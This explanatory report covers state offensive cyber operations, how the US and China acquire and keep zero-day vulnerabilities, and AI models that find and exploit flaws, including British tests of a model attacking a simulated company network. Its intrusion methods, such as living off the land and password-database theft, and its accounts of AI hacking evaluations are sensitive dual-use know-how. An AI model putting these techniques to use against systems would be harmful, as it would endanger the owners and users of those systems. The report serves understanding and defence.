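# Offensive cyber competition between the United States and its adversaries, and its effect on AI development

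## What do states compete over in offensive cyber operations?

An offensive cyber operation is an unauthorized entry into another party's computers to spy, disrupt something or prepare a later attack. The United States conducts such operations, as do the four states that American officials usually name as its adversaries in this field: China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Each of them wants access, meaning a way into systems such as a telephone company's routers or a power station's controllers and a way to stay there unnoticed. They get much of this access through stolen passwords and careless configuration. Well-defended targets leave fewer such openings, so to enter them a government usually needs a software flaw that the defenders do not know about.

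Governments therefore search for these flaws, buy them and keep them secret. *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025), which compares how the United States and China acquire them, calls them a strategic resource. The head of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 used nearly the same words in 2017. But two governments can hold the same flaw without knowing it, and both may lose it if anyone tells the software's maker. Since 2026, AI models have found such flaws in large numbers, and governments now compete over the models too.

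### From discovery to patch

A *vulnerability* is an error that lets someone make software or hardware do what its owner does not want. In 2010, for example, Windows had an error in how it processed shortcut files, the small files that stand for a program or folder. An attacker could put a specially made shortcut on a USB stick and get Windows to run a hidden program without the user's consent. That shortcut was an *exploit*, which is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit takes time and skill, and some vulnerabilities never yield a usable exploit.

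The security company Symantec later found that malicious software called Zlob was using the shortcut flaw by November 2008, and that the worm Stuxnet began using it in March 2010. During those months the flaw was a *zero-day*, a vulnerability for which no fix exists because those who could fix it don't know about it. The name means that the software's maker has had zero days to repair it. On June 17, 2010, the antivirus firm VirusBlokAda reported the worm and its use of shortcut files. Telling the software's maker, and later the public, about a vulnerability so that it can be fixed is called *disclosure*. Microsoft published a warning on July 16 and released a *patch*, an update that removes the flaw, on August 2. From then on the flaw was an *n-day*, publicly known and patched but still open on every computer whose owner had not installed the update.

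A government's *stockpile* is the set of undisclosed vulnerabilities that it keeps for its own operations. Stuxnet exploited four unpatched Microsoft flaws, so its makers evidently had a stockpile. The line between secret and public knowledge can be unclear, though. One of the four flaws, in the Windows printing service, had appeared in a security magazine in April 2009, but Microsoft did not patch it until September 2010. As the Zlob trojan illustrates, a second party may also discover a stockpiled flaw independently, which researchers call *rediscovery* or collision. The first holder often cannot tell when this has happened.

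### What access is for

Espionage is the most familiar use of offensive cyber operations. A group of Chinese hackers that the security industry calls Salt Typhoon broke into telephone and internet companies. By the end of 2024 the White House had counted nine American victims, according to Fortune (2024), and the hackers had taken customers' call records and the private communications of a limited number of people. Donald Trump and JD Vance were among the targets. The FBI had counted some 80 countries as targets and notified at least 600 organisations, according to Defense One's *Salt Typhoon hackers targeted over 80 countries, FBI says* (2025). The group also got into the systems where several carriers store wiretap requests. A foreign service that can read those requests may learn which of its own people the Americans are watching.

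States compete over more than secret software flaws (zero-days), and one of the most damaging espionage campaigns on record needed no stockpile of them. NSA's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), an advisory signed by agencies from thirteen countries, links the activity to at least three Chinese companies that sell services to China's military and its main civilian intelligence service. The agencies had not seen the hackers use any zero-days. The flaws they listed were publicly known, one of them since 2018. In CyberScoop's *FBI: Threats from Salt Typhoon are 'still very much ongoing'* (2026), FBI official Michael Machtinger also said that basic weaknesses had let the intruders in.

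Sabotage is rarer, and Stuxnet is the classic case. The worm attacked the centrifuges at Natanz, where Iran was enriching uranium. Participants in the operation told The New York Times for *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (2012) that the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, wrote the worm with an Israeli unit. They said the programme began under President Bush and that President Obama accelerated it. The builders first planted a small program to map how the plant's computers ran the centrifuges, then rehearsed the attack on similar centrifuges that Libya had surrendered. Natanz had no connection to the internet, so it was important that the worm could spread by removable drive.

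The worm spent weeks inside the plant recording normal operations before it changed the speed of the centrifuges. When it did, it sent the control room signals that everything was running as usual. In December 2010, the Institute for Science and International Security, a group that studies nuclear proliferation, described one attack sequence. The code raised the frequency driving the motors from 1,064 hertz to as much as 1,410 for fifteen minutes, waited about 27 days, and then lowered it toward 2 hertz for fifty minutes.

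The damage Stuxnet did is less certain than its fame suggests, and two accounts date it differently. The New York Times reported that the last attack in the series temporarily disabled nearly 1,000 of 5,000 centrifuges a few weeks after the worm was discovered in the summer of 2010. The institute said Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, and considered Stuxnet a reasonable explanation, though questions remained. The worm also spread beyond its target. By late September 2010, Symantec had counted roughly 100,000 infected computers, about 60 percent of them in Iran.

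States can also use access to prepare for war. A state breaks into a water or power company, takes very little, and stays so that it can shut something down if a conflict comes. American agencies believe a second Chinese group, Volt Typhoon, is doing this. They set out their case in *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), published by CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency. The victims were mainly in communications, energy, transport and water, and some were on Guam. The intruders had kept access to some networks for at least five years.

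The group typically enters through a flaw in a firewall, router or remote-access device, sometimes a zero-day and often an n-day. It obtains an administrator's password, copies the database that stores all of a Windows network's user passwords in scrambled form, and probably cracks them on its own machines. Its operators can then log in as employees. They use tools already installed on the victim's computers, a practice known as "living off the land", which leaves little malicious software for a scanner to detect. After that they do little except return for fresh passwords. At one organisation they probably copied the database from three servers over four years. In one confirmed case they had reached an industrial control system and could have moved to a second.

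The agencies have high confidence that the intruders aim to cause disruption in a crisis. They reported no sabotage, but inferred this aim from the choice of victims and the intruders' lack of interest in data. The inference seems sound to the extent that a small water utility holds few secrets worth five years of effort. Still, a foothold looks much the same whatever the intruder plans to do with it, so a defender who finds one has to guess its purpose.

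### The services involved

In the United States, the NSA collects foreign intelligence from communications and computers, and US Cyber Command conducts military operations in networks. During his first term, President Trump delegated authority over offensive operations to the secretary of defense. DeSombre Bernsen notes that this gave Cyber Command more freedom to act without the president's approval. The Chinese counterparts are the Ministry of State Security, which is the civilian intelligence service, and the People's Liberation Army. Both use private contractors, such as the companies behind Salt Typhoon.

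Russia's best-documented saboteurs belong to the GRU, its military intelligence agency. American prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU's Unit 74455 in connection with destructive malware attacks worldwide (U.S. Department of Justice, *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment of Destructive Malware*, 2020). In April 2026, CISA and partner agencies warned that Iranian-affiliated hackers were exploiting programmable controllers, a type of industrial equipment, across American infrastructure. North Korea's services spy, but they also steal to earn money for the state. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that North Korea stole about $2.02 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025.

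### EternalBlue and the cost of keeping a flaw

A government that finds a vulnerability in widely used software has to choose between disclosing it and keeping it secret for its own use. Disclosure makes everyone safer, including the government's adversaries, but secrecy leaves its own citizens exposed along with everyone else. The best-known example of the harm that keeping a vulnerability secret can cause began at the NSA some time before 2014.

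For more than five years, the NSA used EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in the part of Windows that lets computers share files over a network. According to Microsoft's *MS17-010* (2017), the notice for the eventual patch, an attacker could run code on a machine remotely by sending it specially crafted messages. In Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a reprint of a Washington Post story, one former employee called the intelligence haul "unreal", and another likened it to fishing with dynamite. Early versions tended to crash the target's computer, so a senior supervisor had to approve each use. Staff also knew at the time, one of them said, that if a target noticed the exploit and used it against the United States, the whole Department of Defense would be vulnerable. Some officials discussed telling Microsoft about the flaw, but the NSA kept using the exploit.

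In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools from the NSA. Officials could not say how the group had obtained them. When the NSA learned that the EternalBlue exploit was among the stolen tools, it warned Microsoft, which released a patch on March 14, 2017. About a month later, according to International Business Times' *WannaCry Ransomware Attack*, the Shadow Brokers put the exploit online. This was worse than publishing a description of the flaw, because even a novice could use finished code.

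On May 12, 2017, WannaCry, a worm built around EternalBlue, began encrypting the files on each computer it reached and demanding a ransom. The National Audit Office's *Investigation: WannaCry cyber attack and the NHS* (2017) puts the total at more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries and details the harm to England's health service. The attack disrupted at least 80 of 236 hospital trusts and infected 603 other health organisations, most of them doctors' practices. Five hospitals had to divert emergency patients to other hospitals. The health service identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the true number at more than 19,000. The damage would have been worse if a security researcher had not found and triggered a kill switch in the code that evening. The US government later blamed North Korea for the attack.

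Six weeks later, Russia's GRU used the same exploit in NotPetya, according to *NotPetya (2017)* by CCDCOE, a cyber defence centre in Estonia with ties to NATO. The Russians hid NotPetya in an update to an accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses used. About 80 percent of the affected systems were in Ukraine, but the malware also spread to connected systems elsewhere. The shipping company Maersk alone lost $300 million, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018), and the victims even included the Russian oil company Rosneft, according to The Washington Times (2018). NotPetya looked like ransomware, but its encryption was irreversible, so paying would not have helped. *Precursor Analysis* (2025), from CyOTE, an American programme for protecting industrial systems, puts the damage at an estimated $10 billion across at least 65 countries.

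People still disagree about who was at fault. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, compared the theft to the loss of Tomahawk missiles. Richard Ledgett, who had just retired as the NSA's deputy director, replied to critics of the agency that disclosing every flaw would be "unilateral disarmament". Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon official, thought the system had partly worked, since Microsoft had a patch ready, but that the failure was that nobody was told how urgent it was. His argument has some merit. Both worms struck after the patch was released, when the flaw was already an n-day, and most of the infected machines in English hospitals ran a version of Windows that Microsoft still supported. The health service's technical body had sent alerts in March and April.

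But the security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks*, points out that American infrastructure and national security systems contained the vulnerable software for years before the patch, and nobody could fix it. His argument is stronger in this case. Early disclosure would not have saved an organisation that never installs updates, but it would have given everyone else years to act instead of the eight weeks between the patch and WannaCry, and newer machines would have come with the fix installed. Ledgett objects to disclosing every flaw, which is a different proposal from disclosing one that already worried the people keeping it secret.

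### AI models enter the competition

Until recently, the supply of zero-days depended on how many people could find them. AI models have changed that. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, and is normally kept on servers the developer controls. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. *Distillation* means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and a developer that has fallen behind can use it to gain some of the leader's abilities.

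On April 7, 2026, the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a general-purpose model that, according to CSIS, found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser on its own. Anthropic withheld it from general release and gave it to a select group of companies. Whoever has such a model can run many copies at once to repair their own software or break into a rival's. Intelligence services therefore have a reason to want the model itself and to keep it from one another, much as they already do with zero-days.

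## How do governments acquire zero-days and decide which to keep?

Governments find zero-days through their own researchers and contractors, and buy others through brokers. The United States relies on its own staff and on a secretive market, and a committee of officials decides which vulnerabilities to disclose. China also buys exploits, and since 2021 its law has required companies to report vulnerabilities in their products to the state.

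### The American supply chain

DeSombre Bernsen's study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, is the fullest public account of how exploits reach American agencies. Between June 2024 and March 2025 she reviewed the literature, collected data on hacking contests and interviewed about thirty people, including senior staff at exploit companies in the United States and four close allies, American procurement and intelligence officials, and researchers who study China. Most spoke anonymously. She discloses that many were her colleagues and that one was her husband, who ran a government research programme discussed in the study.

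Her account of the American market comes from people who work in it, but none of her listed interviewees is identified as an official or exploit seller in China, so her account of the Chinese market relies on outside observers. Some interviewees sell exploits to governments and would benefit from the larger budgets she recommends.

Agencies have their own skilled researchers, but she reports that this internal supply is shrinking while demand grows, so they buy more from outside. An outside researcher usually specialises in one product, such as a phone's operating system, and reads its code for mistakes. After finding one, the researcher has to learn whether it is useful to an attacker, whether an exploit for it works reliably, and which versions of the product it affects. Modern phones and browsers have several layers of protection, so a single exploit rarely gives an attacker full access.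 Sellers combine several into an *exploit chain*, in which each exploit gets past one layer, and a company that is missing one of these exploits may buy it from a broker.

In the early 2000s this work took days or weeks. The people DeSombre Bernsen interviewed said it had come to take six to eighteen months, and several estimated that the number of people worldwide who do it consistently was in the low hundreds. Those estimates predate the AI models of 2026.

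Selling a zero-day to the government is also hard, because the seller needs an existing contract to sell through or an acquaintance in the right office. The firms with contracts are mostly large defence companies such as RTX and L3Harris, which pass much of the work to small specialist firms. A researcher without these connections sells to a broker, who may sell to another broker before the vulnerability reaches an agency. A former official of the White House cyber office told DeSombre Bernsen that a researcher who doesn't know the going rate might sell a good vulnerability for $100,000, and that the government might end up paying $750,000 to $1 million. The researcher would then get 10 to 13 percent of the final price. This is one official's estimate for a badly informed seller, and a well-connected firm presumably keeps much more.

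Some agencies buy exploits one at a time. Others pay a company a flat fee for everything it finds in a year, or buy a finished spying service that the company maintains. A small firm may make only one or two sales a year, and a single faulty exploit can put it out of business.

The government's caution adds to the delay and the cost. Agencies want exploits that almost never fail, because a failed attempt can leave traces on the target. They may therefore ask for extra testing, which gives the software's maker more time to find and patch the vulnerability. If the tester competes with the seller, it may steal the idea. Exploit companies recruit in Europe and South America, but many contracts require security clearances, which foreigners generally cannot hold. According to the interviewees, work by foreigners and small firms still gets into classified projects through additional middlemen, who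 each add to the price.

Secrecy also wastes effort. Some agencies won't tell sellers what they want to break into, so sellers spend months on exploits that nobody will buy. Others have bought a company's whole catalogue to hide which item they wanted. Agencies also dislike sharing a supplier, and some firms avoid selling even unrelated products to a second agency for fear of offending the first.

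American technology companies work against these buyers. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for zero-days, tells the product's maker about each one it finds and allows 90 days for a fix before publishing the details. In 2020 and 2021 the team exposed vulnerabilities that Western governments were using in counter-terrorism operations, ending those operations. Adversaries can also steal exploits, which is cheaper than buying them. Since 2022 North Korean hackers have repeatedly targeted vulnerability researchers around the world to steal theirs.

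### China's reporting rule

In July 2021 three Chinese government bodies issued the Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products, which took effect on September 1. According to *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021), a commentary from the law firm Han Kun, a company that provides hardware or software must report any vulnerability in its product within two days to a platform run by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* gives the same deadline and recipient, citing Article 7. Article 7 also requires MIIT to pass the reports to a notification centre of the Ministry of Public Security (the national police) and to CNCERT/CC, the country's emergency response centre for computer networks.

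Many accounts describe a wider reporting duty. The Strategist's *How China is using network vulnerabilities to boost its cyber capabilities* (2022) says it covers any vulnerability that anyone discovers in China. Chambers and Partners' *Cybersecurity 2026*, a guide for lawyers, extends the two-day deadline to organisations that operate networks. Duan and Xie read the rules as requiring those operators only to check and repair their systems, and as giving outside researchers no duty to report. HackerOne's *Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, which includes a translation of Article 6, also uses the verb "encourages" for outsiders. The narrower reading is closer to the wording. The two readings differ less in practice, because once a researcher tells a maker that does business in China, the maker has two days to tell MIIT.

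The rule also bars people from publishing a vulnerability before the maker has dealt with it, unless the maker and the authorities agree. Nor may they give undisclosed details to anyone abroad except the maker. Schneier (2021), in *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits*, thought this only blocked the trade in cyber weapons, because researchers could still warn foreign companies about their own products. A company that refuses to comply, or whose breach has severe consequences, faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (about $7,700 to $77,000 in 2021).

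A large company would hardly notice such a fine, but the state has other ways to apply pressure. In 2021 an engineer at Alibaba found a severe vulnerability in Log4j, a free component used in much of the world's software, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains it. MIIT then suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba for six months, which showed other companies what the ministry expected of them. DeSombre Bernsen treats the suspension as a penalty under the new rule, but the Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022) calls the precise enforcement mechanism unclear.

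### The route to the Ministry of State Security

The Ministry of State Security (MSS) can get these reports even though it is not among the bodies that must receive them, according to *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023). CNCERT/CC runs a vulnerability database and shares its contents with partner organisations, which are supposed to use them to protect their customers. The partners include the Beijing office of the MSS's 13th Bureau and Topsec, a military contractor linked to the hack of the American health insurer Anthem. In an interview about the study (The World, 2024), this arrangement was compared to the US government requiring companies to report vulnerabilities to CISA and telling the CIA and the NSA to partner with CISA on the database.

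The MSS also has its own database, which the 13th Bureau oversees. It belongs to the China Information Security Assessment Center, which specialists on Chinese intelligence identify as part of the MSS, and it is one of four places the 2021 rule lists where outside researchers may send their findings. Private companies can become official partners of the database if they supply enough vulnerabilities. Top-tier partners must employ at least 20 vulnerability researchers and submit at least 35 vulnerabilities a year, five of them critical. The number of partners rose from 15 in 2016 to 151 in 2023.

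Cary and Del Rosso calculated from these quotas that the partners employ at least 1,190 researchers and give the MSS at least 1,955 vulnerabilities a year, at least 141 of them critical. These are the minimums the membership rules require, and nobody outside the system has counted what the companies actually submit. DeSombre Bernsen has newer figures of 324 partner companies and almost 4,000 vulnerabilities. In return, partner companies receive money, honorary titles and better access to government contracts, according to *China's Zero-Day Pipeline*, a report by the American threat intelligence company Recorded Future.

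Chinese documents establish the reporting deadline, the recipients and the quotas. It is reasonable to infer that the reports are used in attacks, but none of these studies traces a particular attack to a report that a company filed under the 2021 rule. The best evidence is from 2017, when Recorded Future compared publication dates and found that the MSS database had delayed publishing severe vulnerabilities, probably while hackers working for the MSS used them. The MSS later wiped the historical data from the database's website. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, states as fact in *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) that the MSS exploits vulnerabilities submitted to the government.

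Counts of attacks have not settled whether China is stockpiling zero-days. In 2022 Microsoft saw Chinese groups using more zero-days and thought the new rule was the likely reason. Cary and Del Rosso cautioned that less than a year of data was too little to establish a trend. Recorded Future later counted twelve zero-days used by Chinese groups in 2023 and five in 2024, and took the decline as a possible sign that China was saving them up. Analysts have therefore read both a rise and a fall as evidence of a stockpile. The counts cover only attacks that somebody noticed and attributed to China, so they are a poor guide to what China holds in reserve.

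### Contests and private firms

China also gets zero-days from hacking contests. Chinese teams did very well at Pwn2Own, an international contest where participants break into popular products for prize money and the makers learn how they did it. By 2018 the government had stopped Chinese hackers from competing abroad, and it required anyone who found a vulnerability at a contest in China to report it to the police ministry. Chinese participation in Pwn2Own fell to zero, and a domestic replacement, the Tianfu Cup, began in 2018.

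Some of the evidence of what happened to the winning exploits comes from internal chats at i-Soon, a Chinese hacking company, which leaked online in early 2024. In them, employees discussed a request to the police ministry for zero-days from the Tianfu Cup (Insurance Journal, 2025). DeSombre Bernsen, who studied the logs, told Insurance Journal that the contest was a "likely vulnerability feeder system" for the ministry. Her own study makes the same claim without the word "likely", and adds that the police used contest exploits against Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, and sent unfinished ones to private firms to complete. The contests have since become less public. There was no public Tianfu Cup in 2024, and the organisers of that year's Matrix Cup, which offered $2.75 million in prizes, released almost nothing about what the winners had found.

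Private Chinese firms do more for their government than American contractors do for theirs. American firms mostly supply tools that government employees use. The Chinese firm I-Soon broke into computers itself and sold the stolen data, along with software for managing such attacks. Its website listed more than fifty clients, many of them provincial and city police bureaus. Large companies such as Huawei and Qihoo 360 have offensive teams that give the vulnerabilities they find to the government, whereas a similar team at Google would get them fixed.

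DeSombre Bernsen's sources also believe that China passes exploits down a hierarchy of hacking groups, in which the most skilled get a zero-day first and the others may use it once somebody discovers it. The sources point to a 2021 attack on Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email server. One Chinese group began exploiting a flaw in it two days before a researcher reported the flaw to Microsoft. Several other Chinese groups were using the exploit before the patch came out on March 2, and a day after the patch Chinese hackers were using it on a mass scale. This pattern fits central distribution, but it also fits groups copying the exploit or buying it from one another.

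The government has also tried to automate this work. *Robot Hacking Games* (Cary, 2021) describes state-backed contests, which began in 2017, for programs that find, exploit and patch vulnerabilities without human help.

### Russia's brokers

Much less is public about how Russia's intelligence services get their exploits, but one broker advertises openly. In 2023 the Russian company Operation Zero raised its top offer for a chain of exploits against iPhones or Android phones from $200,000 to $20 million, though the offer doesn't prove that anyone has been paid that much. The company said it sold only to Russian companies and government agencies.

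Russian buyers have also obtained exploit components from the American supply chain, despite the clearances and audits that slow American purchasing. In October 2025 Peter Williams, a former general manager at Trenchant, the part of L3Harris that develops exploits, pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors said that he had taken at least eight exploit components meant for the United States and selected allies and sold them for cryptocurrency to a Russian broker whose customers included the Russian government. They put the company's loss at $35 million.

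### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to decide whether to disclose or keep a new vulnerability that one of its agencies obtains. "Equities" are the interests that different parts of the government have in the decision. The process began with a 2008 presidential directive, which led to a secret written procedure in February 2010. The public heard little about it until April 2014, when researchers revealed Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that encrypts much of the web's traffic. The government denied a press report that the NSA had known about Heartbleed, and the White House cybersecurity coordinator described in general terms how officials decide whether to disclose vulnerabilities. In November 2017, six months after WannaCry, the Trump administration published a charter for the process.

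Under the charter, an agency submits a newly discovered vulnerability that is not publicly known and recommends disclosing or keeping it. The NSA, as secretariat, notifies the other agencies within one business day. Those with an interest have five business days to agree or object. If they object, the agencies have up to seven more business days to settle the matter before it goes to the Equities Review Board.

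The board has members from ten departments and agencies: State, Treasury, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense, Commerce, the White House budget office, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the CIA. The NSA and Cyber Command take part through Defense, and the FBI through Justice. The board tries to reach consensus and votes if it can't. An agency that disagrees with the result can appeal to the National Security Council. The government aims to tell the product's maker within seven business days of deciding to disclose a vulnerability, and the board reviews the ones it has kept every year.

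The charter favours disclosure "absent a demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the vulnerability for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. It gives the members questions to consider in four groups:

- How widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the vulnerability, and whether users would install a patch
- How useful the vulnerability is for spying, policing or military operations, and whether the government has other ways to get the same result
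- What would happen to relations with industry if companies learned that the government had known
- What would happen to relations with other countries

The charter assigns no weights to these questions, so two boards could give the same answers and still reach different decisions. The board can also choose an option between disclosure and secrecy, such as telling certain users how to protect themselves without revealing the vulnerability.

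Some vulnerabilities never get a full review. The charter exempts those an agency obtained from a foreign government or a company under an agreement that forbids disclosure, along with certain sensitive operations, and keeps the details in a classified annex. The agency reports exempt vulnerabilities to the board's chair, and the other members learn how many there are. DeSombre Bernsen, citing a contractor's chief technology officer and a professor at the National Defense University, adds that an agency can get a waiver if it needs to use a vulnerability immediately for national security.

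When an agency buys access to a device without buying the exploit behind it, the effect can be the same as an exemption from review. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside party to unlock the iPhone of one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. The FBI said it had not bought the rights to the technical details, so it had nothing it could submit for review.

The US government publishes very little about the results. Its first official count covered the 2023 fiscal year, when it disclosed 39 vulnerabilities, ten of them after reconsidering cases from earlier years. It did not say how many it kept, so outsiders cannot calculate how often the board chooses disclosure. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91 percent of the vulnerabilities that went through its own review, but that figure does not show how long the agency used each one before disclosing it.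 EternalBlue would count as a disclosure, even though the NSA used it for more than five years before reporting it to Microsoft. China has published no comparable procedure or figures.

### Nobody but us

One of the charter's questions is how likely somebody else is to find the same vulnerability. The NSA has long had a term, NOBUS ("nobody but us"), for a vulnerability that it believes only the United States can exploit. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, explained the idea to The Washington Post in 2013 using the example of a weakness in encryption that takes "four acres of Cray computers in the basement" to exploit. He argued that if no other country has such computers, the agency has no ethical or legal duty to get the weakness fixed.

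The argument is reasonable when an attack requires a machine or a network position that rivals lack. But exploiting most software vulnerabilities takes only knowledge, which rivals can gain by studying the same product. During the Cold War, a flaw in a Soviet cipher machine mainly endangered the Soviet Union, since Americans used different machines. Today American and Chinese officials use much of the same software. According to DeSombre Bernsen, 99 percent of the world's mobile phones run Apple's or Google's operating system. Hackers everywhere therefore examine the same few products and may find the same flaws.

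A government that buys an exploit has even less reason to be confident that nobody else has it, since the broker may have sold it to several governments. If the exploit turns up elsewhere, the seller can say that another researcher must have found it independently, and the buyer cannot check. DeSombre Bernsen describes a Chinese group that was exploiting a vulnerability from the NSA's collection before the Shadow Brokers leaked the agency's tools. Either Chinese researchers had found the vulnerability independently, or they had caught the NSA using its exploit and reverse-engineered it. The second possibility is a problem for the NOBUS idea, because each use of an exploit may reveal it to the target.

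### Does compulsory reporting give China an advantage?

DeSombre Bernsen thinks China's hacking capabilities will likely exceed America's very soon, if they haven't already. She bases this partly on the number of people involved. China's ten largest national hacking contests average more than 11,000 participants each, while the biggest contest with American government support has about 2,000. The NSA certifies 461 university cybersecurity programmes, but only 21 of them teach offensive operations. These figures are a better guide to future recruits than to present output, since very few contestants will ever write an exploit chain for a modern phone. American companies can also hire foreigners, which Chinese services rarely do, though China has begun to court researchers elsewhere in Asia and in the Middle East.

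Her argument about reuse is stronger. American agencies value stealth, while Chinese agencies mostly care about getting in, because the usual penalties for being caught barely hurt them. The indicted hackers don't plan to leave China, and the sanctioned firms do little business in the West. Chinese agencies can therefore get more use out of each exploit by continuing to use it after the flaw has become an n-day.

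The 2021 rule probably contributes less to a lasting stockpile than its reputation suggests, because companies have to fix the vulnerabilities they report. Cary and Del Rosso cite an estimate that in 2018 and 2019 the average time from report to patch was nine days. If a company files its report on the second day, China's hackers then have about a week before the patch. That is long enough for a well-prepared team to break into some valuable targets, as the Exchange attack showed. But a government that wants zero-days for next year has to get them from contests and contractors, whose discoveries the software makers may never hear about.

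There are signs that some makers take longer to learn of flaws in their own products, which would lengthen the head start. CNCERT/CC's public database used to list a few hundred vulnerabilities a year in industrial control systems, but in 2022 it listed ten. Cary and Del Rosso conclude that MIIT is probably not passing reports on to the makers, because if it were, the makers would have released patches and the database would have listed the flaws. One foreign manufacturer told them that it was reporting its own vulnerabilities to the ministry and getting none back, while reports from researchers in China had dropped sharply. Chinese factories also use foreign control systems, so they are exposed until the flaws are fixed.

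Industry groups had warned about the burden on companies before the rule existed. Commenting on a 2019 draft, DigitalEurope (2019), a trade association, argued that fixed repair deadlines would make companies fix flaws in order of arrival rather than by danger. That objection mostly no longer applies, because the final rule requires only timely repair. But companies must still report within two days, and may have to file before they properly understand the flaw.

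Chinese researchers have lost income and recognition. A winner at a foreign contest could earn hundreds of thousands of dollars, whereas the Chinese government, as the dominant buyer at home, keeps prices low. Yet Chinese researchers supplied 27 percent of the vulnerabilities reported to the reward programmes of Apple, Google Android and Microsoft between 2017 and 2023. Each report lets an American company patch a flaw that Chinese intelligence might have used. American analysts suspect the Chinese security services tolerate the reporting because the best researchers want international credit and might otherwise give up the work.

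Cary and Del Rosso also see a possible benefit for China's defenders. If security companies can read the reports on MIIT's platform, they can program their products to detect an attack before a patch exists. Even so, they advise the United States against building a similar system, partly because foreign spies would want to break into it. The Chinese platform carries the same risk, since anyone who broke in could read about flaws that companies had reported but not yet fixed.

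## How well can AI models find and exploit vulnerabilities?

The most capable AI models can find unknown flaws in widely used software and turn many of them into working exploits with little human help. In December 2026, British testers reported that two models had also broken into a simulated company network without deliberately planted vulnerabilities. Nobody was defending the network, so the result is weaker evidence that the models could break into one with an active security team.

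### How a model searches for flaws

To search for vulnerabilities, a person gives an AI model a program, usually with its source code, a separate computer to run it on, and a short instruction. The model reads the code and looks for places where the programmer relied on something that an outsider can change. Suppose the program sets aside space for a 100-character name but never checks the name's length. The model may guess that a longer name would overwrite data in neighbouring memory, and test this by running the program with one. If the program crashes, the model works out why. If nothing happens, it revises the guess or tries another part of the code. It then writes a report, often with an exploit. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) describes Claude Mythos Preview as working this way, and notes that such a search used to take a skilled researcher weeks.

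Human researchers go through the same cycle, but the operator of a model can run many copies at once on different parts of a program. Testing matters because language models also produce plausible but incorrect bug reports. Someone has to check each report, and a working exploit proves that the flaw is real.

Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically to find and exploit vulnerabilities. Mosk, citing the company, attributes the ability to better reasoning about code and greater autonomy. That makes sense, because looking for a vulnerability, much like ordinary debugging, requires following data through a program and predicting what an unusual input will do. Writing an exploit also takes many failed attempts, so a model has to keep track of a long task. Models had already been improving at long coding tasks. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found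 that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier.

A developer that makes its model better at programming will probably also make it better at hacking, even if it doesn't want to. It can train the model to refuse hacking requests, but the underlying skill is hard to separate from the programming skill it sells.

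### Before Mythos

In August 2023 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that find and repair flaws without human help. China had backed such contests since 2017, but DARPA's entrants could use the new language models. They combined these models with older tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs and record the crashes. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source software and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the software. DARPA put the average cost of a task at about $152. The contest rewarded finding and fixing flaws, so it gave little evidence of how well the systems could exploit them.

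Big Sleep, a joint project of Google's Project Zero and the company's AI laboratory DeepMind, looked for flaws in real software from the start. In November 2024 Google announced that Big Sleep had found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a database program built into most phones and browsers. The developers fixed it before the faulty code reached an official release. In July 2025 Google said the system had found another SQLite flaw, an early case of an AI system rediscovering a zero-day that attackers already knew about and were preparing to use. Google's threat analysts had seen signs of the attackers' plans and given the system clues.

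In both projects, experts had built extensive tooling around the models. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, needed much less.

### Hacking exercises and simulated networks

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body of the British government, tested Mythos Preview partly with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Each exercise tests a particular skill, such as working out what a program does without seeing its source code. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level exercises. No model could complete any of them before April 2025.

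A real intrusion requires many such steps in the right order, across several computers. AISI therefore also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and requires a 32-step attack. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model has to explore the network, exploit flaws, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and finally copy sensitive data from a protected internal database. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to do all this.

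Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The model was still making progress at that limit, so AISI expects that it would have done better with a larger token budget, which a state could afford.

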